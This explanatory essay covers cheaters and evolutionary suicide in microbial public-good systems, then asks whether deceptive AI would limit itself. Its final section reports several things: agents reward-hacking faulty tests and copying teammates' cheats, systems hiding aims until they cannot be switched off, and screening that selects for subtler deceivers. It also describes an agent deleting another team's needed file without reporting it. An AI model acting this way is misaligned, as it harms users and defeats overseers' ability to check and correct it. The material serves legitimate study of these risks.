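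According to The Microbiologist, cheaters that made no surfactant traveled on the surfactant their neighbors made. They became more common with each cycle, until the colonies grew only stunted arms or didn't expand at all. The cheaters ended the swarming without killing the bacteria. Lingchong You, whose laboratory did the work, told the magazine that having to cooperate to grow had made the bacteria more vulnerable to cheaters. In a stirred liquid, food reaches cells wherever they are, so they gain little from other cells' surfactant.

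A swarm covers a large area, but it can still behave as one group if the surfactant carries all the cells along. In *Nonkin interactions between Bacillus subtilis soil isolates*, *Bacillus subtilis* mutants and producers formed a common swarm that covered the entire plate. The researchers followed six populations and started each new cycle with cells from the edge of the previous swarm. These mutants also brought swarming to an end.

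Under this procedure, each swarm started the next one in its own line even if it had spread poorly, so a population with many producers could never replace one with few. If the researchers had pooled all six swarms in proportion to their size, the producers might have lasted longer, provided the swarms differed enough in their share of cheaters.

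## When cheating ends in extinction and when a population can recover

In most of the experiments so far, cheaters became the majority, but the populations met very different fates.

| Population | Public good | Can cheaters live without it? | Highest cheater share | Outcome | Route of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Myxococcus* | Signals for making spores | Not through a famine | Varied between mixtures | Anything from coexistence to extinction | Loss of the last cheaters, or a mutation that restored cooperation (Phoenix) |
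| *P. fluorescens* | Glue that holds up a mat | Yes | 24% of a mat on day three | The mat sank, but cells survived | New glue-making mutants |
| *P. aeruginosa* in a chemostat | Protein-cutting enzyme | Not on protein | About 80% | Three of four cultures fell below detection | Possibly faster-growing cooperators, in the fourth |
| Yeast trading nutrients | Adenine, which feeds the partner that supplies lysine | No | Over 99% | About half the cultures died | Cooperators that took up scarce lysine better |
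| Yeast on sucrose | Sugar-splitting enzyme | Not at the usual daily dilution | About 91% | Persisted until a sudden shock | Cooperators' advantage in sparse cultures |
| Engineered *E. coli* | Signal that turns on antibiotic tolerance | Not with the antibiotic | About 80% | Crash, then partial recovery | Groups founded by cooperators alone |
| Self-copying RNA | Copying enzyme | No | About 99% | Died out in undivided liquid, recovered in droplets | Droplets without parasites |

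The proportion of cheaters is a poor predictor of which populations die out. Yeast on sucrose persisted with 91% cheaters, while *P. aeruginosa* cultures were dying out with 80%. Survival depends more on whether the remaining cooperators can grow at low density.

### Why selection needs a threshold

Theorists usually study evolutionary suicide with a trait that changes in small steps, such as the amount of enzyme a cell makes. The population settles at a steady size for each value of the trait. Vitale and Kisdi (2018) explain that evolutionary suicide may happen when the trait passes a value where this steady state disappears.

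In *Evolutionary suicide and evolution of dispersal in structured metapopulations*, Gyllenberg, Parvinen and Dieckmann (2002) proved for a model of many linked populations that selection can drive a population to extinction only if its steady size drops suddenly to zero when the evolving trait crosses a threshold. If the size shrinks smoothly to zero instead, selection pushes the trait back from the threshold.

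The outcomes differ because of how many cooperators surround the mutant. In the smooth case, a population close to the boundary is very small, so a mutant beyond the boundary, which can't sustain itself alone, dies out. In the sudden case, the population is still large just before the boundary, so the same mutant has plenty of cooperators to live on and can spread until they are gone.

A small model shows the sudden case. Suppose that each cell invests an amount *x* in a public good and that the population has size *N*, in millions. The total supply is *G* = *xN*, and each cell multiplies at a rate of

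*G*/(1 + *G*) − 0.2*x* − 0.2 − 0.1*N*

These terms are the benefit of the good, the growth lost to making it, deaths, and crowding. At any population size, a rare mutant that invests 0.1 less gets the same benefit and has a growth rate 0.02 higher. Selection therefore always favors lower investment.

| Investment | Steady size (millions) | Smallest size that can recover (millions) |
|---|---|---|
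| 1 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.75 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.49 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.48 | None | None |

Investment can fall by a quarter without shrinking the population, although the population then needs more cells to recover from a disturbance. When investment falls to 0.49, the population is still at 70% of its original size. If investment falls slightly further, the population no longer has a steady state and goes extinct.

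*Sudden* here describes the steady size, not the speed of the decline. The *P. aeruginosa* cultures shrank over several days, but they count as a sudden case because they had no smaller steady size at which to stop.

*A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* finds the same one-way pressure in soil microbes that secrete enzymes. In a single isolated site with a large population, a mutant that puts a fraction φ of its resources into enzyme grows at a rate of

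(1 − φ)*A* − *m*

where *A* is the growth that the available food would allow and *m* is the death rate. The residents' enzyme determines *A*, so a rare mutant loses nothing by making less. Investment erodes until the population reaches the extinction threshold. In small populations the outcome is less certain, because chance can eliminate a cheater or let a more generous mutant take over.

The same logic applies to overharvesting. *Self-extinction through optimizing selection* (Parvinen and Dieckmann, 2013) models consumers that live on a resource which can't sustain itself once it becomes too rare. An individual always gains by harvesting more, so harvesting intensifies until the steady state meets the tipping point and both species die out.

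Parvinen and Dieckmann also found that extinction can occur without the steady state colliding with the tipping point. If consumers don't compete directly with one another, the two species begin to oscillate as harvesting intensifies. At some intensity the cycle breaks down, and the next swing drives both species extinct. Strong fluctuations give some warning in this case. *Myxococcus* may face a similar danger when a strong cheater overshoots its threshold between famines, although there the swings come from alternating growth and starvation.

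Yeast on sucrose can fall on either side of the rule, depending on how much of the culture the experimenter removes. By the growth rates in Chen and colleagues' model, cooperators in a nearly empty culture would increase by 28% a day at a daily dilution of 450-fold, while cheaters would decline by 21%. Cooperators could then recover from almost any number. At the 667-fold dilution that Sanchez and Gore used, both types decline when sparse, so there is a boundary between populations that recover and populations that go extinct.

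Even at that dilution, selection brought the cultures to a mixed steady state far from the boundary. Selection had made them fragile, but they died only when the researchers abruptly diluted them more, so these deaths weren't evolutionary suicide in the strict sense.

The existence of a threshold doesn't guarantee that evolution will push a population across it. Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*, showed that evolutionary suicide can't occur in one standard class of models that track individuals' ages. For it to happen, a mutant's success must depend directly on the residents' strategy as well as on the state of the environment.

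The rule about smooth declines also has exceptions. In *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*, a predator's adaptation brings it smoothly to a point where a competing species can invade, and the invasion causes an abrupt shift that eliminates the predator. So a smooth boundary may protect a population only as long as no other species can invade beyond it.

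*Cheating Promotes Coexistence in a Two-Species One-Substrate Culture Model* is harder to reconcile with the rule. In its model, the enzyme producers evolve to make less and less enzyme and dwindle to nothing. This is probably because nothing washes food out of the closed system. Even a sparse population can then keep food available, so a mutant that makes less enzyme always has some to exploit.

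In this model, adding a second species that makes no enzyme stops the decline by reducing the advantage of producers that make less. But this works only while producers get first access to the food. If food diffuses away too quickly, the cheating species eliminates the producers and the system collapses.

### When thinning out favors cooperators

Some populations recover before they reach the threshold because cooperating becomes advantageous as their density falls. Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli (2006) modeled this in *Evolutionary games and population dynamics*, using the same payoffs as Moreno-Fenoll and colleagues' simulation of engineered *E. coli*. In both models, *r* sets how much benefit each contribution yields.

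Cooperating is advantageous only in small groups, so selection depends on the average over all the groups that form. With eight places per group and an *r* of 3, cheaters do better on average when more than about 31% of the places are full. Below that density cooperators do better, which can halt the decline.

Whether this feedback saves the population depends on how productive the good is (*r*). For groups of eight and a death rate of 0.5, an *r* of 2.3 leads to extinction because cooperators gain the advantage too late or too weakly. Above about 2.77, the two types can coexist in steady numbers. Hauert and colleagues later corrected their original analysis to add a narrow range just below 2.77 in which both types survive but their numbers keep rising and falling. These swings grow quickly as *r* decreases, and then the population dies out.

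Even with an *r* of 5, some populations die out if they start too sparse or with too many cheaters. Smaller groups make cooperation worthwhile, but an individual benefits only if its group has at least one other member.

This protection depends on the model having only two fixed types. *Adaptive dynamics of cooperation may prevent the coexistence of defectors and cooperators* lets the size of each contribution evolve. When *r* is low, selection keeps favoring smaller contributions until the population falls below its threshold and dies out. A short experiment with one cooperating and one cheating strain may therefore make coexistence look more secure than it would be if intermediate types had time to evolve.

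The engineered *E. coli* come closest to the case that Hauert and colleagues described, because a crash left groups so small that some contained only cooperators. RNA in droplets recovered in a similar way. Cooperators also have an advantage in sparse populations of yeast growing on sucrose, but there the advantage arises because each cell keeps a little of the sugar it releases, however large its group. In the *P. aeruginosa* chemostat, stirring kept all the cells in one large group, and cooperators gain no advantage at any density in Schuster and colleagues' model of that system.

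*P. fluorescens* mats don't fit either theory of extinction, because cheaters that sink a mat remove one steady state but leave another, in which the cells live in the broth.

### How quorum sensing can hasten extinction

In the model of Hauert and colleagues, cooperators do best when the population is sparse. Bacteria that use quorum sensing stop making their public good at such low densities. This limits what cheaters can take, but it also leaves the population without the good when it may need it most.

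In *Cheater suppression and stochastic clearance through quorum sensing*, Moffett, Thomas and colleagues measured this trade-off in a model of small populations, where chance affects every birth and death. They compared cooperators that use quorum sensing with those that always make the good. Quorum sensing lowered the cheaters' chance of reaching fixation at every production cost they examined, unless producers also had privileged access to the good. Its effect on the population's survival varied.

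| | Cheap good, no other food | Costlier good, some other food |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of production, as a share of the good's maximum benefit | 10% | 15% |
| Growth possible without the good, on the same scale | 0 | 20% |
| Effect of quorum sensing on the average time to extinction | Shorter for established producers with one new cheater | Longer for every mixture of the two types |

When the public good takes few resources to make, switching off production at low density saves little and deprives a sparse population of its only food. Quorum sensing makes more sense when production takes many resources and the cells have something else to eat. Moffett and colleagues found the harm in the first case under all 625 combinations of the other settings they tried, although some starting mixtures with more cheaters lasted longer with quorum sensing. The benefit in the second case reversed under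 some settings.

Moffett and colleagues call the harmful case a weak form of evolutionary suicide, in which chance fluctuations drive the population extinct sooner but no steady state disappears. They didn't model how quorum sensing would evolve, so they haven't shown that selection would lead a population to this outcome.

In Lynn and colleagues' chemostat, quorum sensing held back the cheaters but also reduced the supply of enzyme. By Schuster and colleagues' theorem, though, cheaters would also destroy a well-mixed chemostat population that lacked quorum sensing.

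### The chance of a rescue by mutation

Evolutionary rescue can still save a population that has passed its threshold. For new mutations, the chance of this is roughly

1 − exp(−2*Nug*/*r*)

Here *N* is the number of individuals when the decline begins, and *u* is the rate of rescue mutations per individual per generation. The mutant population grows by a fraction *g* each generation, while the ancestral population shrinks by a fraction *r*. *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* (Orr and Unckless, 2014) uses this result for mutations at a single gene, and *Surviving environmental change* (Tanaka and Wahl, 2022) explains its parts.

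If the population shrinks by a fraction *r* every generation, a total of *N*/*r* individuals live before it disappears, and they produce *Nu*/*r* rescue mutants on average. Most of these mutants die out by chance while they are still rare, and each has a probability of only about 2*g* of surviving. The expected number of successful mutants is therefore about 2*Nug*/*r*, which the formula converts into the probability of having at least one.

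Suppose that *u* is one in 100 million, *g* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.2. A million cells then produce an average of 0.05 rescue mutants during the decline, and the chance of rescue is about 1%. With 100 million cells, the average is five mutants and the chance is about 63%. At this growth rate, 2*g* slightly overestimates the chance that a mutant's lineage survives. The more exact equation that Tanaka and Wahl use lowers the 63% chance of rescue to about 59%.

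Mutants that existed before the decline can also rescue the population. Orr and Unckless show that these mutants are the more likely source of rescue if their initial share exceeds *u*/*r*, or one cell in 20 million in this example. Rescue by a new mutation tends to come later, after the population has shrunk further. By their formulas, a rescued population that started with 100 million cells would shrink for nearly 60 generations, to one or two thousand cells, before it began to grow.

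That low point is a serious problem for a population that lives on a public good. The formula assumes that each mutant's descendants succeed or fail independently of the other cells, but a cell that has regained the ability to make an enzyme may still starve, because one cell can't digest enough food for itself in a large volume of liquid.

*Positive interactions within and between populations decrease the likelihood of evolutionary rescue* includes this problem by giving the population a critical size, *K*, below which even adapted mutants decline. The mutants must reach that size before their ancestors fall to it. The time available for a useful mutation to arise is therefore roughly

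ln(*N*/*K*)/*r* − ln(*K*)/*g*

The first term is the time the ancestors take to fall to the critical size, and the second is the time one mutant's descendants take to reach it. With 100 million cells and a critical size of 100, the result is 23 generations. About 99% of the mutants that would ever arise do so within that time, so the chance of rescue is still close to 63%. With a critical size of 1,000, the result is negative, so on average even a mutant present at the start would be too late.

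A tenfold increase in the number of cooperators needed can therefore make a likely rescue almost impossible. A higher mutation rate wouldn't help, because rescue is limited by the time one mutant's descendants need to multiply.

In the same study's simulations of two species that depend on each other, an outside stress was killing both, so both had to adapt to survive. Waite and Shou's yeast survived more easily. Adaptation by one partner was enough, because the main problem was a shortage of one nutrient.

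Regaining cooperation is also usually harder than losing it. Suppose 300 single-base changes could break an enzyme gene. Any of them could produce a cheater, but exactly undoing the damage requires one particular change. If that change is 100 times rarer than the rescue mutations in the example, the chance of rescue for 100 million cells drops from 63% to 1%. If the cell has lost the whole gene, no small mutation can restore it.

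Cells can sometimes get around this by changing a different gene, as Phoenix did. *P. fluorescens* can recover even more easily, because a mutation in any of many genes is enough and the population doesn't have to acquire one before dying out. This is why mats re-form routinely, while Phoenix was a surprise.

Larger populations usually have a better chance of rescue, but Tanaka and Wahl found that populations of intermediate size can be the most likely to die out. This happens when the gene a population will need is slightly harmful beforehand, as a gene for cooperation may be while cheaters are spreading. Chance can make such a gene common in a very small population, while mutation supplies enough copies in a large one. If the gene lowers fitness by 0.1%, selection starts to outweigh chance at around 1,000 individuals. The result is consistent with the idea that when a population is divided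 into small groups, a few of them may keep their cooperators by luck.

*Cooperation can promote rescue or lead to evolutionary suicide during environmental change* (2020) points out that cooperation which raises the birth rate may also keep a population large enough to adapt to changing conditions. So the low odds above apply to populations in which cooperation has already failed and don't imply that cooperative populations always adapt poorly.

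### The conditions for collapse

Five conditions together make collapse likely, though the evidence for some of them is better than for others.

| Condition | Experiment that supports it | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The population can't live without the good | *P. fluorescens* survived the loss of its mats, while *P. aeruginosa* fed only on protein collapsed | Different species |
| Makers keep no private share of the good | Yeast on sucrose survived a takeover, and its cooperators keep about 1% of the sugar they release | Different systems |
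| The population keeps losing individuals | Mixed cultures of yeast on sucrose persisted at the usual dilution, but most died at a higher one | Same strains, two dilutions |
| Everyone shares one well-mixed pool | RNA hosts and parasites vanished in undivided liquid but recovered in droplets | Same starting RNA, two treatments |
| Cooperators recover too slowly | Yeast on sucrose survived a stepwise increase in dilution, but most cultures died when the same increase came at once | Same strains, two speeds |

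The evidence is strongest for the last three conditions because the researchers changed each condition directly. The evidence for the other two comes from comparing organisms that differ in many ways, though theory also supports them. Allen and Nowak note that cooperators and cheaters may coexist in models where cooperators get back some of the benefit they produce. If all the benefit goes to others, cooperation should disappear unless some other mechanism supports it.

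A population can lose individuals even when no experimenter removes them. The yeast that traded nutrients starved to death in closed tubes, and *Myxococcus* lost most of its cells in each famine. The important condition is that survivors have to replace the dead using a shared good that is running out.

The clearest exception is to the pattern that mixing favors cheaters. In Luo and colleagues' experiments with swarming *P. aeruginosa*, cheaters invaded on a solid surface but not in liquid. Separation helps cooperators only if it keeps the public good near the cells that produce it.

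The condition about recovery can decide the outcome even when the other four hold. Those four apparently held in all the mixed chemostat cultures, yet one avoided collapse. In the yeast that traded nutrients, chance mutations determined which cultures from a single mixture survived and which collapsed. Conditions like these can show that a population is in danger, but they can't predict which cultures will die.

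## Whether the dominance of deceptive AI would limit itself

Cheaters in a flask can spread until they destroy what they live on. If deceptive AI systems outcompeted honest ones, would they ruin themselves in the same way? Here, a deceptive system, or deceiver, is one that gains users, resources or copies by giving a false impression of its work or aims.

The question arises only if deceptive AI would become dominant, and Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that it probably would. Natural selection acts on any systems that vary and compete, with or without genes, as long as the successful ones pass on their features. AI systems pass on theirs when developers build new systems from those that did well. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between militaries to favor agents that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power.

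*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates this argument and calls a trait selfish if it expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. This definition covers much more than cheating. One of the paper's examples is an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that they understand less well. Such an AI may do excellent work, and then it doesn't deplete anything it depends on. Hendrycks is also describing one species gaining at another's expense, whereas the laboratory cheaters mostly exploited their own close relatives. Selection could therefore favor selfish AI without favoring the kind of cheater that makes a laboratory population collapse.

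In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), a reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich compare AI development to domestication, in which people decide which animals breed and can choose docile ones. Developers decide which AI systems to copy and buyers decide which to pay for, whereas nobody makes such choices in a flask of bacteria. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks, however, that AI systems that escaped supervision and reproduced by themselves could become dangerous in the way he describes.

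Domestication works only on traits that the breeder can see. Boudry observes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that when people try to destroy something that replicates, the copies best at evading them go on to multiply. Suppose a developer screens 100 deceptive models, 90 of them crude and 10 subtle, with tests that catch 90% of the crude ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Nine of each kind get through. The screening has removed 82% of the deceptive models, but subtle ones now make up half of the remainder, up from a tenth. If the developer builds the next generation from models that passed, the same tests will catch a smaller share of the deceptive ones.

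### What the argument needs

The argument that deceivers would limit themselves is an inference from the laboratory cases, not a finding about AI. It needs four premises:

- Deceivers live on something that honest systems or people supply, and it runs short as deceivers spread.
- Deceivers can't or won't supply it themselves.
- The shortage reaches them before they learn to do without it.
- Some honest systems, or people able to build them, survive to start again.

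If nobody honest survives, the deceivers may still decline, but nothing better replaces them.

### Living on other people's trust

Deceptive AI could depend on trust or on useful work that others do. Trust falls only when people discover a deception, so a deceiver that nobody catches doesn't reduce it. A shortage of useful work is more like a shortage of enzyme in the flask, which affects every cell. If AI inspectors falsely report that they have checked a power grid, equipment will eventually fail, and the data centers that run the inspectors may lose power even if nobody discovers the fraud.

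AI safety researchers worry a good deal about a third possibility, in which a system does its work well for as long as people can switch it off but hides aims it will pursue later. Such a system is deceptive, but until it acts on those aims it behaves like a cooperator, adding to the supply of useful work and gaining people's trust over time. During that period it doesn't deplete the useful work or trust it depends on, so the self-limitation argument doesn't apply to it.

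Economics has a close parallel to a collapsing culture for the case of deceivers that do poor work. George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) that hidden bad quality can close a market that both buyers and sellers want. In his example, used cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. A seller values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. At a price of *p*, owners offer only cars with a quality below *p*, so the average car for sale has a quality of *p*/2 and is worth 0.75*p* to a buyer, and nobody will pay *p* for it. This holds at every price, so no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

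A similar calculation applies to AI. Suppose an honest system does a job that is worth $100 to the buyer and costs $60 to provide. A deceptive system produces something that looks the same but is worth nothing and costs $10 to provide. Buyers can't tell the two apart in advance, but they know how common each is and will pay up to the average value.

| Honest share of jobs | Most a buyer will pay | Honest profit per job | Deceptive profit per job |
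|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $90 | $30 | $80 |
| 70% | $70 | $10 | $60 |
| 60% | $60 | $0 | $50 |
| 59% | $59 | −$1 | $49 |
| 0% | $0 | −$60 | −$10 |

Deceivers earn $50 more per job whatever the price, so they have reason to expand faster. When the honest share drops below 60%, honest providers lose money and leave. Buyers then pay nothing, and the deceivers leave too. The deceivers' advantage over their competitors stays the same until the market collapses, as in the worked example of the dying flask.

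The market limits the deceivers only because buyers know how common they are. If buyers believe that 90% of providers are honest when only 20% are, they keep paying $90 for jobs worth $20 on average. Every seller does well, and the deception can continue until the buyers notice or run out of money.

Akerlof also described institutions that keep such markets open, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. In the example, at a price of $70, a guarantee that refunds every deception a buyer discovers makes honesty more profitable only if buyers discover more than 71% of deceptions. If deceivers must also pay a fine equal to the price, the threshold falls to 36%. Brand names help because customers come back. A deceiver that loses each customer after one sale earns $60 from that customer, while an honest provider has earned more than that by its seventh sale to the same customer. Licensing,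 or independent testing, lets buyers pay different prices for different systems, so honest providers no longer have to accept a price lowered by deceivers.

All of these require somebody to detect deception, though not necessarily before the sale. They would do little against a system that does sound work while hiding its aims.

### Cheating that comes and goes

The obligate cheaters in the laboratory couldn't make the public good no matter how scarce it became, whereas a language model that cheats on a task can often do the same task honestly.

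Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, showed how easily AI agents switch to cheating. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. He told them not to get around the tests and to report any problem they couldn't solve as written. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. Vaid then put it in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions. Of the agents that saw in the record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

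The model was the same throughout, so cheating spread by imitation, whereas cheaters in a flask spread by reproducing. Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbors. Cheating rose from 11% of agents to 30% in three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. They returned to honesty far more easily than *Myxococcus* returned to cooperation, since Phoenix needed a rare mutation.

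The case for collapse is weaker if deceptive agents can return to honest work once cheating stops benefiting them. But this flexibility also makes deception harder to eliminate. An agent that cheats only as much as its environment can sustain might last indefinitely, because it would never cause the shortage that was expected to stop it.

No resource ran short in Vaid's experiments. The label "accepted" kept its value however many cheaters received it, because nobody had to use the code afterwards. Outside an experiment, people would eventually find that accepted code didn't work and stop trusting the label, as buyers do in Akerlof's market. The experiments therefore show how fast cheating can spread but not whether it undermines itself.

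Models also differ greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where Vaid showed it an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the task.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, gives a wider comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on ordinary tasks in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios, compared with 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rate, 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

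These figures don't measure the exploitation of a public good. An agent that tampers with a scoring program harms the user who set the task, but it doesn't use up anything that other agents need to cheat. One of Gray Swan's cases comes close to involving a shared resource. Faisal describes an agent that had to free space in a storage area used by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team still needed and finished without filing a report.

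### Fishing the lake empty

Unlike a bacterium, an AI system might foresee a collapse and hold back. Researchers have tested this by giving groups of language-model agents a resource they can exhaust.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation called GovSim. In its best-known version, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. The group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, which is 10 per agent. If each agent takes 11, the stock at the start of each month falls from 100 to 90, 70 and 30, and they empty the lake in the fourth month. The stock never recovers if it falls below 5 tons.

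Two similar games replaced the fish with pasture and clean water. The researchers ran each of the three games five times per model, and a run counted as a success if the resource lasted 12 months. GPT-4o did best, with eight successes in 15 runs (53.3%). Claude 3 Opus had seven and GPT-4 Turbo six, while most models had none.

Discussions helped the agents conserve the resource, and when the researchers removed them, the better models overused it by 22%. Survival also lengthened by an average of four months when the researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory about what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount. Piatti and colleagues based this sentence on the moral test "What if everybody does that?" But it also gave the agents the exact sustainable limit, so part of the benefit may have come from not having to calculate it themselves.

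The researchers also added a newcomer to an established group of four and told it to maximize its own profit. GPT-4o's successes fell from eight to five out of 15. Chance could easily produce a drop of that size, but the catches also became much less equal. In one run, the others talked the newcomer into taking less.

The fish in GovSim grow back by themselves, unlike an enzyme, which cells have to make. GovSim's agents don't reproduce, so a greedy one can't leave more copies of itself. Its experiments test whether agents restrain themselves, while Vaid's test whether cheating spreads. A direct test of self-limitation would have to let cheating spread among agents that all depend on the honest work it replaces.

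Newer models had mixed results in later studies. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found that groups of DeepSeek-V3 agents and groups of GPT-4o agents kept the fishery going for the full 12 months, but GPT-4o mini and all the Llama and Qwen models tested did not. The groups that lasted took less than half the fish in the first month. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) found that groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents, which use a model trained to reason at length, survived significantly longer than groups using the other models. The researchers had told some agents to be altruistic and others to be selfish. Smaller models often lasted longer when selfish, and altruistic agents sometimes took too little and starved.

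Reasoning well isn't enough if one member has more power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) used a similar pool that doubled each round. When all agents had equal power, only groups of o4-mini exhausted it. The researchers then gave one agent control over the others. Across six models, the amount the leader took closely predicted how long the pool lasted (correlation −0.93), while the models' scores on reasoning tests predicted it poorly. In one of those tests, the models judged whether a leader's announcement about the pool was true. A group can work out that its leader is lying and still lose the pool if it has no way to stop the leader. Six models are too few for the exact correlation to mean much, but the explanation is simple enough to be believable.

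*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments that suggest the same conclusion. In some, stronger reasoning didn't reliably lead to cooperation, and in others, capable models failed to coordinate even when they would have lost nothing by doing so.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents write their own laws. Five agents again shared a fishery for 12 rounds, but each needed seven units of fish per round and starved if its catch and savings fell short. Agents could propose laws, written as short computer programs, to limit catches, share savings or expel a member, for example. A checker tested each law before the group voted on it. Rehm ran every condition 40 times, five with each of eight models. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, which are not among the strongest available in late 2026.

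In the richest fishery, the group could take 50 units a round and needed only 35. In the poorest, the lake shrank until it yielded 28, enough for four agents.

| Fishery | What the agents could do | Runs completed without starvation |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for five | Talk only | 21 of 40 |
| Enough for five | Pass laws by majority vote | 30 of 40 |
| Enough for four | Talk only | 0 of 40 |
| Enough for four | Pass laws by majority vote | 1 of 40 |
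| Enough for four | Pass laws, with longer reasoning | 11 of 40 |
| Enough for four | Pass laws, with 100 units in reserve | 11 of 40 |
| Enough for four | Let one agent enact laws alone | 6 of 40 |

Nearly half the groups that could only talk failed even though there was plenty of fish. Laws seemed to help, but the improvement isn't statistically significant once Rehm corrects for making six such comparisons.

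In the poorest fishery, the agents often saw that they needed to expel a member but refused to do it. They regularly drafted laws to expel someone, but across all three fisheries they passed only 1.6% of those whose preview named the member to be removed. To find out why, Rehm put different versions of one such law to a vote. It passed 8% of the time when it named someone to leave at once, and 55% of the time when it delayed the removal until a later crisis.

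Waiting to expel someone probably hurt a group's chances. All seven groups that first expelled someone in the opening rounds survived without starvation, compared with one of the six that waited until the sixth round or later. Rehm treats this only as a hint, since groups that acted early may have been in better shape to begin with.

A reserve worked differently, by giving the groups time to share what they had. In 10 of the 11 successful runs, all five agents remained at the end.

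None of these agents was habitually trying to deceive the others, so the experiments provide little evidence about how a group of deceivers would behave. They do weaken the idea that intelligent systems would stop before ruining what they depend on. Some agents did stop, mostly when they could talk, knew the limit and had enough for everyone. Those conditions would be harder to meet among deceivers, because agents that can't trust each other's reported catches can't easily agree on a limit.

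### Doing without people

AI systems currently depend on people to make chips, generate electricity, maintain data centers and pay for their output. If deception ruined the economy that provides all this, deceptive systems would decline too. But AI might stop depending on people, much as *P. aeruginosa* in some patients' lungs stops depending on shared siderophores.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, explains how AI could reach that point. Economies and states have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over those roles, this need disappears, and people lose much of their influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen without a sudden leap in AI capability or any openly hostile system. Every task that machines take over also removes a way that people could hurt deceptive AI by withdrawing.

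The outcome therefore depends on whether the support that deceivers receive falls faster than their need for it. Suppose people supply twice as much support as AI systems need today. If deception halves the supply every two years and automation halves the need every three, the supply falls below the need after six years and the deceivers decline. If the rates are swapped, the supply never falls below the need. These figures are invented, but they show that a fairly small difference in rates can determine whether deceivers collapse or become independent.

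Nobody knows what the real speeds would be. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', and notes that they all assume technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. If social breakdown instead closed chip factories before machines could run them, AI systems would lose support they still needed. Automated factories and power plants would also have to work properly, and deceivers that only pretended to run them would again depend on something that nobody was producing.

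The shortage might affect people long before it affected AI systems. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how AI could push people out of paid work until they can't afford basic necessities. The AI systems that replaced them could still be running well at that point.

### Starting again after a collapse

Cooperators recovered in divided populations when the groups crashed at different times and exchanged few cells. AI systems are less separated than those groups were. A developer can run millions of copies of the same model and change them all with one update, and one agent's cheat can spread to a whole team through a shared record. If deception emerged in a widely used model, its failures might appear in many places at once.

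AI has an advantage over bacteria because a developer can store an honest model and restore it unchanged years later, much as experimenters revive frozen cells. The wide gaps between models in Gray Swan's tests also suggest that some would stay fairly honest while others did not.

But restoring a stored model brings back the ability to do honest work without restoring buyers' trust. In the example of the $100 job, nobody would pay an honest provider $60 if it returned to a collapsed market, because buyers would assume it was another deceiver. It would face the same problem as a lone enzyme producer in a dying culture. Independent tests that buyers trusted could solve this problem by letting an honest provider find customers even while most of its competitors were deceptive.

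The people who would have to rebuild might be among the casualties. When cheaters kill a culture, the cooperators die too. In Rehm's poorest fishery, an average of fewer than one of the five agents was left at the end of a run when they could only talk or pass laws by vote. In the AI case, people are among the cooperators. A collapse severe enough to stop deceptive systems would itself be a disaster, since it could involve failed power grids, a ruined economy or the loss of skills that people had handed over to machines.

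Population collapse is the slowest way to stop cheaters. Unless they have evolved a defense, bacteria can't remove a cheater before the food runs out. But developers can withdraw a deceptive model while most others are still honest, and buyers can stop paying for it. They can do this only if they recognize the deception, and only while the model still depends on them.
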